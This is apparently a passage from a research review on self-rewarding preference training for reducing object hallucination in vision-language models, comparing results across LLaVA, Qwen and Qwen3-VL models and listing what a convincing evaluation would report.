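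The gains from self-rewarding look smaller on newer models, as with CSR on Vila-7B and Han and colleagues' method on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, but two cases are too few to establish a general rule.

The reductions are likely smaller for models that hallucinate less because fewer of the objects the judge rejects are really wrong. When the combined judge rejected 35% of objects, it removed 246 real objects and 161 hallucinations from Qwen2.5-VL-7B's output, excluding miscounts. For Qwen3.5-9B, which had hallucinated more, it removed 166 real objects and 330 hallucinations. A weaker judge is probably not the reason, since Wang and Lai's self-check distinguished real from invented objects on COCO with an AUROC of 0.93 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 0.95 for Qwen3.5-9B, compared with 0.90 for LLaVA-1.5-7B.

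Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-4B with SARGO and several existing preference methods. One of these, mDPO, does not use self-rewarding. It lowered CHAIR_S by 12%, compared with 35% on LLaVA-1.5-7B in its original paper, but the drops on AMBER were 27% and 29%, respectively. mDPO may therefore have worked about as well on Qwen3-VL-4B, with CHAIR's miscounts hiding part of the effect. Coverage fell more on the newer model, though. OPA-DPO and SymMPO, two of the other methods, lowered CHAIR_S from 55.0 to about 44 but also lowered coverage from 74.2 to below 67. SARGO avoided this loss by using object labels to reward coverage directly.

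### Errors other than objects

The large reductions are also in the easiest kind of error to count. For OmniLMM, the drop was less than half as large when people looked for errors of any kind. The comparison at the start of this section has no results for video or medical images, where the typical errors and the judge's accuracy could be quite different.

### What a convincing evaluation would report

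- Hallucination, coverage and length for the same captions, next to the untrained model's captions cut to the same coverage.
- Invented objects outside the list used in training, with people checking a sample of everything the program counts.
- The share of present and absent objects that the model affirms in yes/no tests, as two separate numbers.
- The untrained model with its own self-check applied while it writes.
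- Several training runs, including one on the same pairs with random labels.
- At least one current model, with test images that the team has checked against the training set.
- Human counts of wrong attributes, numbers and relations.
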